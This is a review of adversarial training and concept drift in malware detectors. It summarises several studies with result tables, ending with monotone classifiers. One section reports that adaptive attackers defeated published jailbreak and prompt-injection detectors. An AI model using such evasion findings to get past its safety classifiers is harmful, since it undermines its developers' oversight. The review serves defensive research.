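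For text, the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms and the unrealistic one changed letters. For botnet traffic, both attacks used the gradient, but the realistic one kept related features consistent. For Windows malware, the realistic attack altered actual programs and ran them in a sandbox, while the three unrealistic ones changed only feature values. The table shows the share of realistically attacked items that each classifier labelled correctly.

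| Task | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 75.4% to 76.8% | 95.2% |

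Training on unrealistic attacks worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnets, helped somewhat with text and didn't help with Windows malware. Raising the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 left robustness unchanged, and four times as much training on altered letters never matched the results with synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small number of unrealistic attacks brings no improvement, a larger number won't either.

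They explain the differences by comparing how each attack moves an item's feature values. If a is the change made by the unrealistic attack and b the change made by the realistic one, their cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity between the two attacks' directions is 1 if both push the same way and 0 if the directions have nothing in common. It averaged between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. Both botnet attacks also changed the same feature most, the amount of data sent through one port, so training a detector to rely less on that feature prepared it for either attack.

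The researchers also measured how far each attack moved an item, as a multiple of the distance to the nearest correctly classified item with the label the attacker wanted. The realistic malware attack averaged 42.26, roughly 2,000 times as far as the unrealistic ones, which averaged 0.01 or 0.02. This gap is a reason to be cautious about the malware result, which shows that training on tiny changes does not prepare a detector for huge ones. Training on larger feature-space attacks might have worked better. The researchers also retrained the detector only once, whereas Tong and colleagues needed ten rounds.

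One of the unrealistic malware attacks obeyed every rule the researchers could write down about how the features depend on each other, but it was no more useful for training than the others. It changed only the features that count bytes, while the real attack also changed many that describe which system functions a program uses. A detector can therefore train on valid feature values and still learn little about what attackers will do.

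The other two domains also have weaknesses. The realistic botnet attack, too, altered feature values, and the researchers trust its design to produce values that real traffic could have. The detector for Rbot performed poorly even on unaltered traffic. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious item above a random benign one, was 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

For text, it is debatable which attacks are realistic. Dyrmishi and colleagues call changing letters unrealistic, partly because a spelling checker stopped 87% of the successful attacks of this kind, compared with 7% of those that used synonyms. But when Ke and colleagues paid people to get spam past a filter, they mostly changed letters and hardly ever used synonyms. A spam filter that does not correct spelling would need to withstand both changed letters and synonyms.

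### Raw files and a commercial antivirus model

Some malware detectors read a program's raw bytes instead of a list of chosen features. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues made attacks on these detectors fast enough to use in adversarial training. In the best case, this training cut one attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. Ordinary data augmentation did not stop the strongest attacks, but training on a generic gradient-guided attack improved robustness.

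Lucas and colleagues also found that training on a low-effort version of a malware attack, which takes less computation, usually made the detector more robust to the full version. Training on some attacks also protected against other types of attack. Both results are more encouraging than those of Tong and colleagues, whose detectors trained on EvadeML often failed against other attacks.

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) hardened a machine-learning model that is part of a widely known commercial antivirus. The model's input is a report of what a program did in a sandbox, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran. They used reports on 8,600 benign programs and 17,600 malicious ones from three malware families.

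Their attacker was a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. At each step it could add or replace an entry in the report, but not remove one, and a real program had to be able to produce the altered report and still work. The reward was 1 for evading the model and 0 for failing. After each round of attacks, the researchers retrained the model on original and altered reports, and repeated this 15 times. Finally, they trained a new attacker from scratch against the hardened model. The table gives the attack success rates for the model that separates malware from benign programs.

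| Training | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| On gradient attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| On feasible changes | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The limits on changes were generous, since the average report had about 1,000 entries. Before hardening, as few as ten changes were often enough for an attack to succeed. Hardening also cut the success rate of attacks on a second model, which identified the malware family, from almost 100% to 0.5% or less. Training on gradient attacks barely helped either model.

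Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a guarantee. A model is robust with probability p if and only if the best possible attacker earns an average reward of 1 − p. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its average is the success rate. If the best attacker succeeds 2% of the time, p is 0.98. But as with the min-max objective, the developer can measure only the attackers that training has found, and a better one may exist.

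The attacks used to test the hardened model made the same set of changes as the attacks used to train it. The result is strong evidence that the model resists attackers who can make those changes, but the study did not test it against a different kind of attack, like the ones that defeated EvadeML-trained detectors.

The researchers edited the reports directly instead of rebuilding and running a program for every attack, and checked by hand that a few real programs could behave as the edited reports described. They estimate that running every altered program would have taken about seven years on their equipment, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. Unlike an attacker, a defender doesn't have to produce working malware and needs only the feature values it would have. The work by Tong and colleagues on conserved features relies on the same idea.

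### When realistic attacks help

By 2024, considerable evidence supported training on realistic attacks if developers had the resources to generate them. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024, later revised), Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues argue that the benefit depends on the rest of the system. They trained more than 1,000 Android detectors and ran more than 3,000 evaluations, which took more than six months.

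The detectors were linear SVMs, decision trees and deep neural networks. They used either 10,000 of DREBIN's features, most of which are absent from any one app, or a set of 379 features called RAMDA. The feature-space attacks used for training were PGD and JSMA. PGD, the repeated gradient attack used by Madry and colleagues, looks for changes that fool the detector with high confidence, while JSMA finds less extreme changes. The realistic attacks, used for both training and testing, were PK-Greedy, a white-box attack from Pierazzi and colleagues, and EvadeDroid, a black-box attack.

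Training on realistic attacks gave the neural network with DREBIN's features rather narrow protection. When trained on PK-Greedy, a realistic attack, it gained 63.6% robustness against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. When trained on JSMA, which alters features without regard to whether the app would still work, it gained 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. A developer who tested only against PK-Greedy would have chosen to train on PK-Greedy and gained almost no protection against EvadeDroid.

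Training on realistic attacks helped more with RAMDA's compact features than with DREBIN's. The linear SVM trained on EvadeDroid gained 31.7% robustness against PK-Greedy with RAMDA's features, but 0.5% with DREBIN's. Neural networks trained on EvadeDroid with the compact features were strongly protected against both realistic attacks. Bostani and colleagues think that an attack can explore more of the weak spots when there are fewer features. Feature-space training showed a similar but smaller difference. Of 20 neural networks trained on JSMA with different limits on the number of changes, 12 recovered more than half of the robustness they lacked against PK-Greedy with DREBIN's features, and 17 with RAMDA's.

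Searching for the most damaging change also mattered less than the min-max objective would suggest. Detectors trained on JSMA were more robust than those trained on PGD, a stronger attack, in exactly half of 240 comparisons. The most damaging change to a list of feature values may be one that no real app can make, so training on it does not necessarily help a detector resist real attacks. Linear SVMs were an exception and usually gained more from PGD, especially with DREBIN's features.

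Bostani and colleagues also varied the share of malware altered during training from 10% to 100%. Robustness generally rose with the share, which contradicts Dyrmishi and colleagues' conclusion that more unrealistic attacks don't help. The two results are compatible if the attacks in the Android study changed features in roughly the right direction, while those in the Windows study did not. Raising the limit on how many features an attack could change had less effect. Limits between 100 and 800 features brought little or no benefit over smaller ones and sometimes made detectors worse.

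The two groups do agree that training worked best when it altered the same features that the real attacker later altered. A developer can check this overlap by counting how often each feature changes in training and in a realistic attack. Bostani and colleagues found the overlap a better guide than the smoothness of the detector's decision boundary, which did not reliably predict robustness.

Some of their results were erratic. With compact features and PGD training, a decision tree's robustness against PK-Greedy was 58.1% at a limit of 50 features, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. Real attackers don't change between a limit of 50 and one of 55, so small differences between single training runs are weak evidence that one setting is better than another.

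### The cost on unaltered apps

Training on attacks can also make a detector worse at classifying unaltered apps. The next table gives the F1 scores that Bostani and colleagues report for these apps. The limit on changed features differs between rows, so scores are best compared within a row.

| Detector and features | Ordinary training | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy (realistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
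| Neural network, DREBIN | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| Linear SVM, DREBIN | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Decision tree, DREBIN | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Neural network, RAMDA | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| Linear SVM, RAMDA | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |

The neural networks lost little or nothing. The linear SVMs lost up to 19.5 points when trained on feature-space attacks, but at most one point when trained on PK-Greedy. A deep network can treat an impossible combination of values separately, but a linear detector has one weight per feature, so it cannot block the combination without also changing how it scores real apps that share some of those values.

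A fall in F1 score from 86.1% to 72.6% is serious for a product. If the detector's two kinds of error are equally common, a score of 72.6% means it misses 27.4% of malware and 27.4% of its alarms are false. A linear SVM trained on PGD resisted attacks better, with relative gains above 60% on DREBIN's features, but few users would accept it.

Bostani and colleagues recommend deep networks with compact features and realistic training attacks. For detectors with many sparse features, they consider unrealistic attacks acceptable as long as the model is not linear. Their recommendations leave out a drawback of compact features that appears in the table. Before any hardening, the neural network scored 6.1 points lower with RAMDA's compact features than with DREBIN's, a far larger loss than the one from adversarial training.

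The study by Lucas and colleagues also supports training on realistic attacks. According to Bostani and colleagues, it found that training on unrealistic attacks could make raw-byte detectors robust but significantly worsened their clean performance. In the botnet results of Dyrmishi and colleagues, however, training on realistic attacks lowered the AUC for Virut from 80.0% to 71.9%, while training on unrealistic attacks lowered it only to 78.8%.

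An overall score can also hide a drop in detection. In the PDF tests, Hidost still had an AUC above 99% after feature-space training, but it caught noticeably less malware at false positive rates below 1%. A malware detector has to work in that range because it scans so many benign files.

### What a defender should measure

A developer should start with the detector's robustness before hardening. Bostani and colleagues warn that the final figure alone can mislead, and propose a relative measure:

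relative gain = (robustness after − robustness before) / (100% − robustness before)

SL2013 and the Windows detector of Dyrmishi and colleagues were each trained on the realistic attack used to test it. SL2013 then caught 96% of attacked files, up from 16%, and the Windows detector caught 95%, up from 76%. Training therefore closed 95% of SL2013's gap to full detection, but only 80% of the Windows detector's.

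The test attacks should produce files that meet all four conditions of Pierazzi and colleagues. Malware that still runs does not meet them if routine cleaning would remove the change before classification. At least one test attack should also differ from those used in training, because training on a single attack often protects against only that attack.

A black-box attack can be a stronger test than a white-box one. Neural networks trained on PGD were in most cases less robust against the black-box EvadeDroid than against the white-box PK-Greedy. The two attacks make different changes to an app, and for these detectors the kind of change mattered more than what the attacker knew. A developer therefore needs to test with both.

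The attacker must also be able to respond to the finished detector. In the antivirus study, each retrained model caught nearly all of the attacks made against its predecessor, even in early rounds when new attacks still often succeeded. Measuring the final model's robustness required training a new attacker against it. The test also needs enough attacks, because if none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Even a thorough test covers only the abilities the developer gave the attacker, and real attackers may later gain new ones.

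The developer should test the detector on the same unaltered files before and after hardening, and compare how much malware it catches at the false positive rate it will have in use.

Finally, the developer should train the chosen detector several times with different random numbers. Bostani and colleagues recommend fixing the random numbers, because repeating every run was impractical in their study of more than 1,000 models. Fixing them lets others reproduce a result, but doesn't show whether different random numbers would have reversed it. Someone choosing between two or three detectors can usually do the extra runs, unless the training attacks are very slow. With PK-Greedy, one pass through the training data could take 15 hours, even after the researchers had cut the time per attack from over 200 seconds to about one.

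## What happens when the adversary keeps changing

Researchers usually attack a detector soon after training it, with existing tools. But a deployed detector has to work for months or years, while benign software changes, malware authors react to being caught, and new evasion tools appear. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) points out that most robustness tests assume the data don't change, and that researchers have mostly studied drift and evasion separately. Several groups measured the two together in 2026.

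### Three kinds of change

Ordinary drift would happen even if nobody ran a classifier. The mix of items can change, and so can the share that is malicious. A feature's meaning can also change, for example when a permission that mostly malware requested becomes common in benign apps. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) call all three changes temporal drift.

An adversary may also change because the classifier works. The spammer in the repeated game of 2004 kept switching words for this reason. He could have added any of those words from the start, but had no reason to until the filter blocked something.

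An adversary can also gain a new capability, which lets it make changes that were impossible before. Spammers did so when they began putting their text into images. McFadden and colleagues call this capability drift.

In the min-max objective, each kind of change affects a different term. Ordinary drift replaces the examples xᵢ, a provoked change is a new choice of δᵢ from the same set Δ, and a new capability enlarges Δ. A developer can keep up with ordinary drift by training on recent items, and can anticipate provoked changes by attacking each new version of the classifier. Neither method helps against a capability missing from Δ, which the developer has to discover and add to the simulated attack.

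The three are hard to tell apart in practice because the developer sees only that this month's malware differs from last month's. Malware authors might pack their files in a new way to evade a detector, or only because it is cheaper. McFadden and colleagues note that drift in malware is at least partly connected to evasion, since malware authors work on both at once.

### Organizing a detector around drift

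*Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) treats change as normal for a security classifier. According to Baqazi's lecture slides on the paper, if Xₜ(x) is the probability of meeting item x at time t, the population drifts whenever Xₜ differs from Xₜ′ at some other time t′. The developer responds to drift with a series of models Hₜ instead of a single one. Drift is adversarial if someone designs the changes to evade the classifier now or to make evasion easier later.

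Their first proposal was to train a separate classifier for each malware family and combine the results. The developer can train each classifier to separate its family from all other files, or only from benign ones. With the second option, a sudden increase in new files from one family changes only that family's classifier, so the detector doesn't get worse at recognizing the others.

Kantchelian and colleagues also wanted a detector to respond reliably to corrections. If an analyst finds that the detector has missed an important piece of malware, the next version should catch it. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. It accepts some errors on the training data because a model that fits every example perfectly may do badly on new ones, and because some of the labels may be wrong. They therefore added a blacklist and a whitelist to the learned model, so that corrections to the most important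 items always take effect. The lists don't cover altered copies of listed files, so the learned model still has to classify those.

To study how to test such a detector, they split a set of dated malware in mid-April, with 60,000 malicious files in each period, and trained SVMs that had to keep false positives below 1%. They concluded that tests must respect the order in which files appeared. The usual alternative, random cross-validation, tests on a random part of the files, so a detector may be tested on March's malware after training on April's, which is impossible in real use.

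### Active learning

Keeping a classifier up to date with ordinary drift requires new labels. These take a lot of work, because an analyst has to take each program apart by hand or run it in a sandbox and study what it does. In active learning, the developer uses the classifier's scores to choose which new items the analyst labels, then updates the classifier with those labels.

The most common rule selects the items the classifier is least certain about. Suppose five new apps arrive, and the detector estimates their probabilities of being malware at 2%, 46%, 57%, 93% and 99%. If an analyst has time to label two, the rule selects the apps at 46% and 57%. Labels for the other three would probably confirm the detector's predictions and change the detector very little.

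In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) treated expert reviewers as a scarce resource and found that just 80 reviews a day raised the share of malware detected from 72% to 89%.

When an adversary is trying to evade the detector, the rule misses the malware that the analyst most needs to see, such as a malicious app that scores 2%. If the attacker stops changing a file as soon as it gets through, its score is still close to the threshold and the rule will probably select it, but a few more changes move the score too far away for the file to be selected. Selecting some files at random would find a few of these, but the analyst would also have to label many files that don't improve the detector.

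### An attacker that learns how to evade

The most extensive evidence on how adversarial training holds up against change comes from REPLICANT, a reinforcement learning agent by McFadden and colleagues that modifies Android malware. At each step, the agent either inserts a fragment of working code from a benign app or submits the malware to the detector. It loses a point for each insertion and each submission that the detector catches, and it earns at least as many points for a successful evasion as it could lose beforehand. The agent therefore learns to evade the detector with few changes and few attempts.

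The detector under attack returns only a label, so the agent first trains on a surrogate detector. McFadden and colleagues built 42 detectors by combining seven detector types, three feature sets and two training years. They used each as a surrogate for attacks on all 42, with the surrogate and target trained on different apps. Across all 1,764 pairs, the agent got 78.8% of detected malware past the target within twenty submissions. Sending the target unchanged files that had fooled the surrogate worked only 43.3% of the time, so the agent's skill at evasion transferred to other detectors much better than the evasive files did.

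Much of this success came from the code fragments themselves. When the researchers randomly chose the insertions and when to submit the malware, 59.4% of it still got through.

For adversarial training, they gave the attacker white-box access to the detector's scores and ran a retraining loop for 15 rounds. Each round trained a new agent against the current detector and added every distinct evasive app the agent found during training to the detector's training data. With a fixed amount of agent training per round, the number of new attacks fell sharply after five rounds, so they doubled the amount every five rounds. A developer who had kept the amount fixed might have taken the drop as proof that the detector was secure.

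They compared this with training on APG, a greedy attack based on work by Pierazzi and colleagues, which always picks the fragment that lowers the score most. The table shows attack success rates after 15 rounds, on malware from the two years after the training period. All the detectors use DREBIN's features, and the last four are neural networks.

| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on APG, attacked by APG |
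|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SVM with evened weights | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| **Mean** | **9.9%** | **16.3%** | **62.4%** | **35.6%** |

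Training on REPLICANT cut that attack's mean success rate to 9.9% and APG's to 16.3%, although the training did not include APG. Training on APG was much less effective. It left the linear SVM completely vulnerable even to APG, and it made the random forest resistant to APG but not to REPLICANT.

McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. APG makes the same choices every time and reuses a small set of fragments, whereas an agent that is still learning tries many combinations, and all the successful ones go into the training data. This fits Bostani and colleagues' finding that training on a greedy attack gave rather narrow protection.

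Results varied widely around the mean of 16.3%, and APG still got 51.2% of the malware past HCC. APG also inserted fragments from the same collection as REPLICANT, so only its way of choosing among them was new to the detectors.

Adversarial training lowered the mean F1 score on clean data in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%, and the score of the SVM with evened weights fell from 78.7% to 60.8%. Over three years without updates, however, the mean score was slightly higher with the training (29.5%) than without it (26.7%), perhaps because the generated variants resembled some later malware.

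### When the attacker gains new capabilities

McFadden and colleagues then repeated the training with only half of the code fragments. REPLICANT's mean success rate was 8.7% when the attacker was limited to the same half. They gave the attacker the other fragments back in five equal steps and measured the success rate after each. It was 91.3% with the full collection.

The returned fragments were not especially hard to defend against. When the researchers had included all the fragments in training, attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time. The detectors failed because they had learned to discount only the benign code they had already seen inside malware. Similarly, a spammer can still fool a filter that has learned to discount three innocent words by using three others.

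Training on varied attacks helped much less when the attacker had new fragments. Against detectors trained on APG, REPLICANT's success rate rose from 49.5% with no new fragments to 96.1% with all of them. Training on REPLICANT instead lowered the success rate by about 41 percentage points in the first case and about 5 in the second.

The test was severe because it doubled the attacker's capabilities and gave the attacker white-box access. A real malware author would probably acquire new techniques more slowly and would have to find out which ones worked. But the fragments came from benign apps, and anyone can collect more of those. McFadden and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adding new capabilities to the training attacks, just as they keep adding new samples to follow drift.

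### Updating a hardened detector for three years

Ordinary drift makes evasion easier even if the attacker learns nothing new. In the black-box tests, REPLICANT got 70.0% of initially detected malware past the detectors when the malware and the training data came from the same year. The rate rose to 78.7% for malware one year newer than the training data, 89.4% for two years and 95.4% for three. A likely reason is that an outdated detector catches new malware by a smaller margin, which a few insertions can remove.

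The researchers therefore compared five ways of maintaining a detector over three years. Their data contained 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. For active learning, they selected the 400 apps the detector was least certain about each month, roughly one in twelve, and used the labels of those apps to update it. The last row of the table shows their own method, robust active learning, which runs one round of adversarial training each month on newly collected malware and adds the evasive apps to that month's update. All figures are averages over the three years.

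| Maintenance | F1 score on unaltered apps | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training once, no updates | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training once, then active learning | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Active learning with new attacks each month | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

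Active learning nearly doubled the F1 score but barely hindered the attackers, because the monthly samples contained none of their altered apps. In a real deployment, some of those apps would reach the analysts, so active learning alone might do a little better.

Applying active learning to a hardened detector gradually undid the hardening, and attack success rose from almost nothing to about 20%. Each update contained only ordinary apps, in which benign code is a sign of a benign app, so the detector probably began to rely on it again. Adding new attacks to every update prevented this and lowered the F1 score by only 0.8 points compared with active learning alone.

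The researchers trained the attackers in this test at the start and never let them learn from the updated detectors, so over the three years the detectors had to adapt only to changes in the apps. A comparison with the earlier experiment suggests how much this matters. The fixed white-box attacker got 0.1% of its malware past detectors that had gone through adversarial training once, whereas a new attacker trained against such detectors got 9.9% past them. The 0.6% for robust active learning is therefore good evidence that monthly updates need not erase what a detector has learned about old attacks. An attacker who also updated every month would almost certainly succeed more often, but nobody measured how much more.

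Attack success rates also leave out malware that the detector misses without any attack. Suppose that a detector hardened once catches 300 of 1,000 malicious apps, and an updated one catches 500. If attacks on the detected apps succeed 0.1% of the time against the first and 0.6% against the second, the first still catches about 300 and the second 497. The updated detector is much better, even though its attack success rate is six times as high. Neither is good, since a detector with an F1 score of 49% misses about half of all malware if it raises as many false alarms as it misses malicious apps.

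### Robustness that does not carry over

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) made new attacks against each monthly version of AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to adapt to drift with few labels. AdvDA converts each program into an image and passes it to a neural network. Every month, the developer retrains it on the same older malware and 500 newly labelled files. Training penalizes internal features that differ between the old and new files, so the network comes to rely on features they share. The researchers tested each version on the following month's malware, from August to December 2024. In every month, at least a quarter of the malware families were new.

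One attack, PGD, used full knowledge of the network to change every pixel of the image slightly. The other, MalGuise, altered the program itself and used only the detector's score. It redirected some of the program's function calls through an added section of code containing instructions with no effect, so the program still worked.

The table compares the original detector with four hardened versions. PGD could change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The third column gives the share of unaltered malware that each version caught, and the last gives the time needed for each monthly update.

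| Training | PGD success | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| On PGD, changes up to 2 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| On PGD, changes up to 8 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| On MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| On MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

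Training on MalGuise gave no protection against PGD. Training on PGD made little difference to MalGuise's success rate, which varied so much from month to month that the gap between 12.9% and 10.2% may be due to chance.

This result fits the earlier evidence that training works best when it alters the same features as the later attack. PGD spreads tiny changes over the whole image, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. The REPLICANT result, in which training on one attack protected most detectors against another, looks like the opposite but fits the same evidence, because REPLICANT and APG both insert the same fragments of code.

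The second row shows a small case of capability drift. Against the detector trained on changes of up to 2, PGD succeeded 3.2% of the time when the attacker kept to the same limit and 75.9% of the time when the attacker could make changes four times as large. Training on the larger changes restored most of the protection, but the detector then missed 42.5% of unaltered malware, compared with 29.7% before hardening.

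More adversarial training was not always better. Extending the MalGuise attacks to the older malware lowered the attack success rate by only 1.9 points, but the detector then caught less than half as much unaltered malware. The attacked files had replaced the originals in training, and the researchers think the resulting training data resembled neither ordinary malware nor the new month's files.

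PGD evaded the detectors trained on MalGuise every time, but it is a feature-space attack, so this doesn't mean that malware authors could evade them as easily. The failure of the detectors trained on PGD against MalGuise is more worrying, because MalGuise produces real files. The number of files tested was sometimes small, because the researchers attacked only malware that every version caught beforehand, so that they could compare the versions on equal terms. This left between 54 and 541 files, depending on the month and the permitted false positive rate.

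Li, Akil and Bertino suggest running two detectors side by side, each hardened against one of the attacks, and raising an alarm if either flags a file. An attacker would then have to get past both at once, but their false alarms would add up. The researchers have not yet tested the idea.

### Attacker and detector in alternation

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) used a retraining loop like RAD and let the attacker respond after every round. The attacker used MAB-Malware, a tool that learns by trial and error which changes to a Windows program get it past a detector. The changes include adding benign content, renaming sections of the file and rewriting code without altering its behaviour. The detector was a random forest.

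The experiment was run separately on three malware families and compared an ordinary detector, a detector retrained once, and one retrained until few attacks still succeeded. The table gives the share of malicious test files that evaded each detector when MAB-Malware attacked it directly.

| Malware family | No retraining | Retrained once | Retrained repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
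| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

A single round was nearly enough for Mokes but almost useless for DCRat. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the original detectors' results, because the attack evaded both about 96% of the time.

The number of new attacks per round was also a poor guide to progress. For DCRat, the tool found 155 evasive files in each of three rounds and then no more. For Strab, it found 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 in five rounds. A developer who stopped after the third round because the attacks seemed to be running out would have missed the 99 in the fourth.

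Jurečková and colleagues describe the final detectors as having "near-total immunity", which is too strong for tests of this size. They used 500 files per family, half of them benign, and kept only some for testing. Judging by the reported percentages, each family had about 50 malicious test files. Even if no attack succeeds on 50 files, the true success rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The 1.89% success rate for Strab is one file out of 53. The reported average number of queries per successful evasion for Strab rose from 31 to 3,118, but the second number must come from that single file.

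The attacker was also limited to a fixed list of possible changes, though it could choose new combinations of them after each round. The study is therefore good evidence that repeated retraining can deal with provoked change, at least for one tool, one type of classifier and small samples. When the loop stops finding attacks, the developer knows only that this tool can find no more. REPLICANT's jump from 8.7% to 91.3% came from adding to a list of this kind.

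### Detectors for prompt injections and jailbreaks

Developers of language models now also use security classifiers to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that a model reads on a user's behalf. Like spam filters, these classifiers label text as malicious or benign, and attackers can reword the text until it passes.

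*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapted to the defence could get past all 12 defences it studied, including several detectors. The original evaluations of most of these 12 had reported almost no successful attacks. The paper also found that training on a fixed collection of attacks did not protect models against new ones.

Later results are mixed. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks reduced the detection rates of existing jailbreak detectors to nearly zero. *WARD* (2026) describes a prompt-injection detector hardened against adaptive attacks. It caught nearly all injections even when the attacker also targeted the detector, while existing detectors missed many more. Some of those tests used the kinds of attack it had been hardened against, so they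 are weaker evidence of how it handles new kinds. The language models behind such detectors also remain vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), about a third of prompt injections succeeded against even the most robust model when the attacker was allowed the full number of attempts.

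## Defences that restrict or conceal the classifier instead

Detectors hardened against attacks that used one collection of benign code fragments failed once the attacker obtained new ones. A developer can instead build a classifier in which adding benign content never makes a file look less malicious, even if that content is new. Other developers try to prove that no small change to a file can alter its label, or they keep part of the classifier secret.

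### Scores that cannot fall

In a monotone classifier, the malware score never falls when the value of a feature rises. Suppose each feature is 1 if a file contains something and 0 if it doesn't. Let x be the features of a detected malicious file, x′ its features after the attacker has added content, f the score and t the threshold. Then:

x′ ≥ x, because adding content can only turn zeros into ones

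f(x′) ≥ f(x) > t, because f is monotone, so the file is still labelled malicious

In a linear classifier, monotonicity means that no weight may be negative. The spammer who got a mortgage advertisement through by adding "seminar", "grandma" and "invoice" relied on three weights of −1.2. A monotone filter would give every innocent word a weight of zero or more, so the spammer couldn't lower the message's spam score however many he added. But the filter also couldn't use such words to recognise a legitimate message about a mortgage.

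In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to Windows programs. They started with the roughly 200,000 features used by Miller and colleagues' detector and considered in which direction an attacker could easily change each kind of feature. They dropped features that are easy to change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept about 100,000.

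They also redefined some features so that a monotone classifier could use them. An attacker can easily remove a program's digital signature but would struggle to get one from Microsoft, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing. The classifier can therefore still use evidence that a program is harmless, as long as attackers can't forge it.

In tests on 1.1 million programs, where the training scans were always older than the test scans, the monotone classifier caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary classifier with all the features caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It ranged from 8 to 20 points over five test dates. The two classifiers differ in both their features and the monotone constraint, so the comparison doesn't show how much each lowered detection. The researchers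 also ran no attacks, and the protection depends on their judgement of which changes are easy for an attacker to make.

Using the two classifiers together recovers most of the loss. Incer and colleagues labelled a program malicious if either classifier did, and set stricter thresholds because the false alarms add up. The pair caught 73% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. An attacker limited to the easy changes cannot reduce the 56 percentage points that came from the monotone classifier, but can still reduce the other 17.

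Microsoft has used monotone models in this supporting role in its Defender antivirus since late 2018. They detect less malware overall than Defender's ordinary models, but on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that nothing else catches. Microsoft's monotone models do not use digital signatures, because some attackers have obtained genuine signing certificates by impersonating registered businesses.

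*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes the same constraint for logs of what a program does as it runs. Each new log line can raise the probability that the program is malicious but never lower it, so later harmless activity cannot reverse an alarm.

### Monotone features

The monotonicity constraint protects a detector only if the attacker's changes push its features upwards. Suppose 30 of the 100 strings in a file are suspicious and the detector uses their share, 30%, as a feature. Adding 100 harmless strings halves the share to 15%, which can lower a monotone classifier's score.

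Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, measured how much this matters. They ran eight attacks on each of 200 malicious Windows programs and counted the programs for which a detector withstood all eight. With EMBER, a standard feature set that includes shares of this kind, ordinary boosted trees withstood every attack on 75.0% of the programs and monotone ones on 73.5%. With 40 features chosen by hand to be hard to lower, the monotone trees withstood every attack on all the programs, but their AUC was only 76.2%. Ordinary trees with the same 40 features withstood every attack on 99.0% of the programs and had an AUC of 92.3%, so most of the protection came from the choice of features.

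They also made one of the few direct comparisons with adversarial training, giving each defence the same 1,033 attack examples. All the detectors below use EMBER features.

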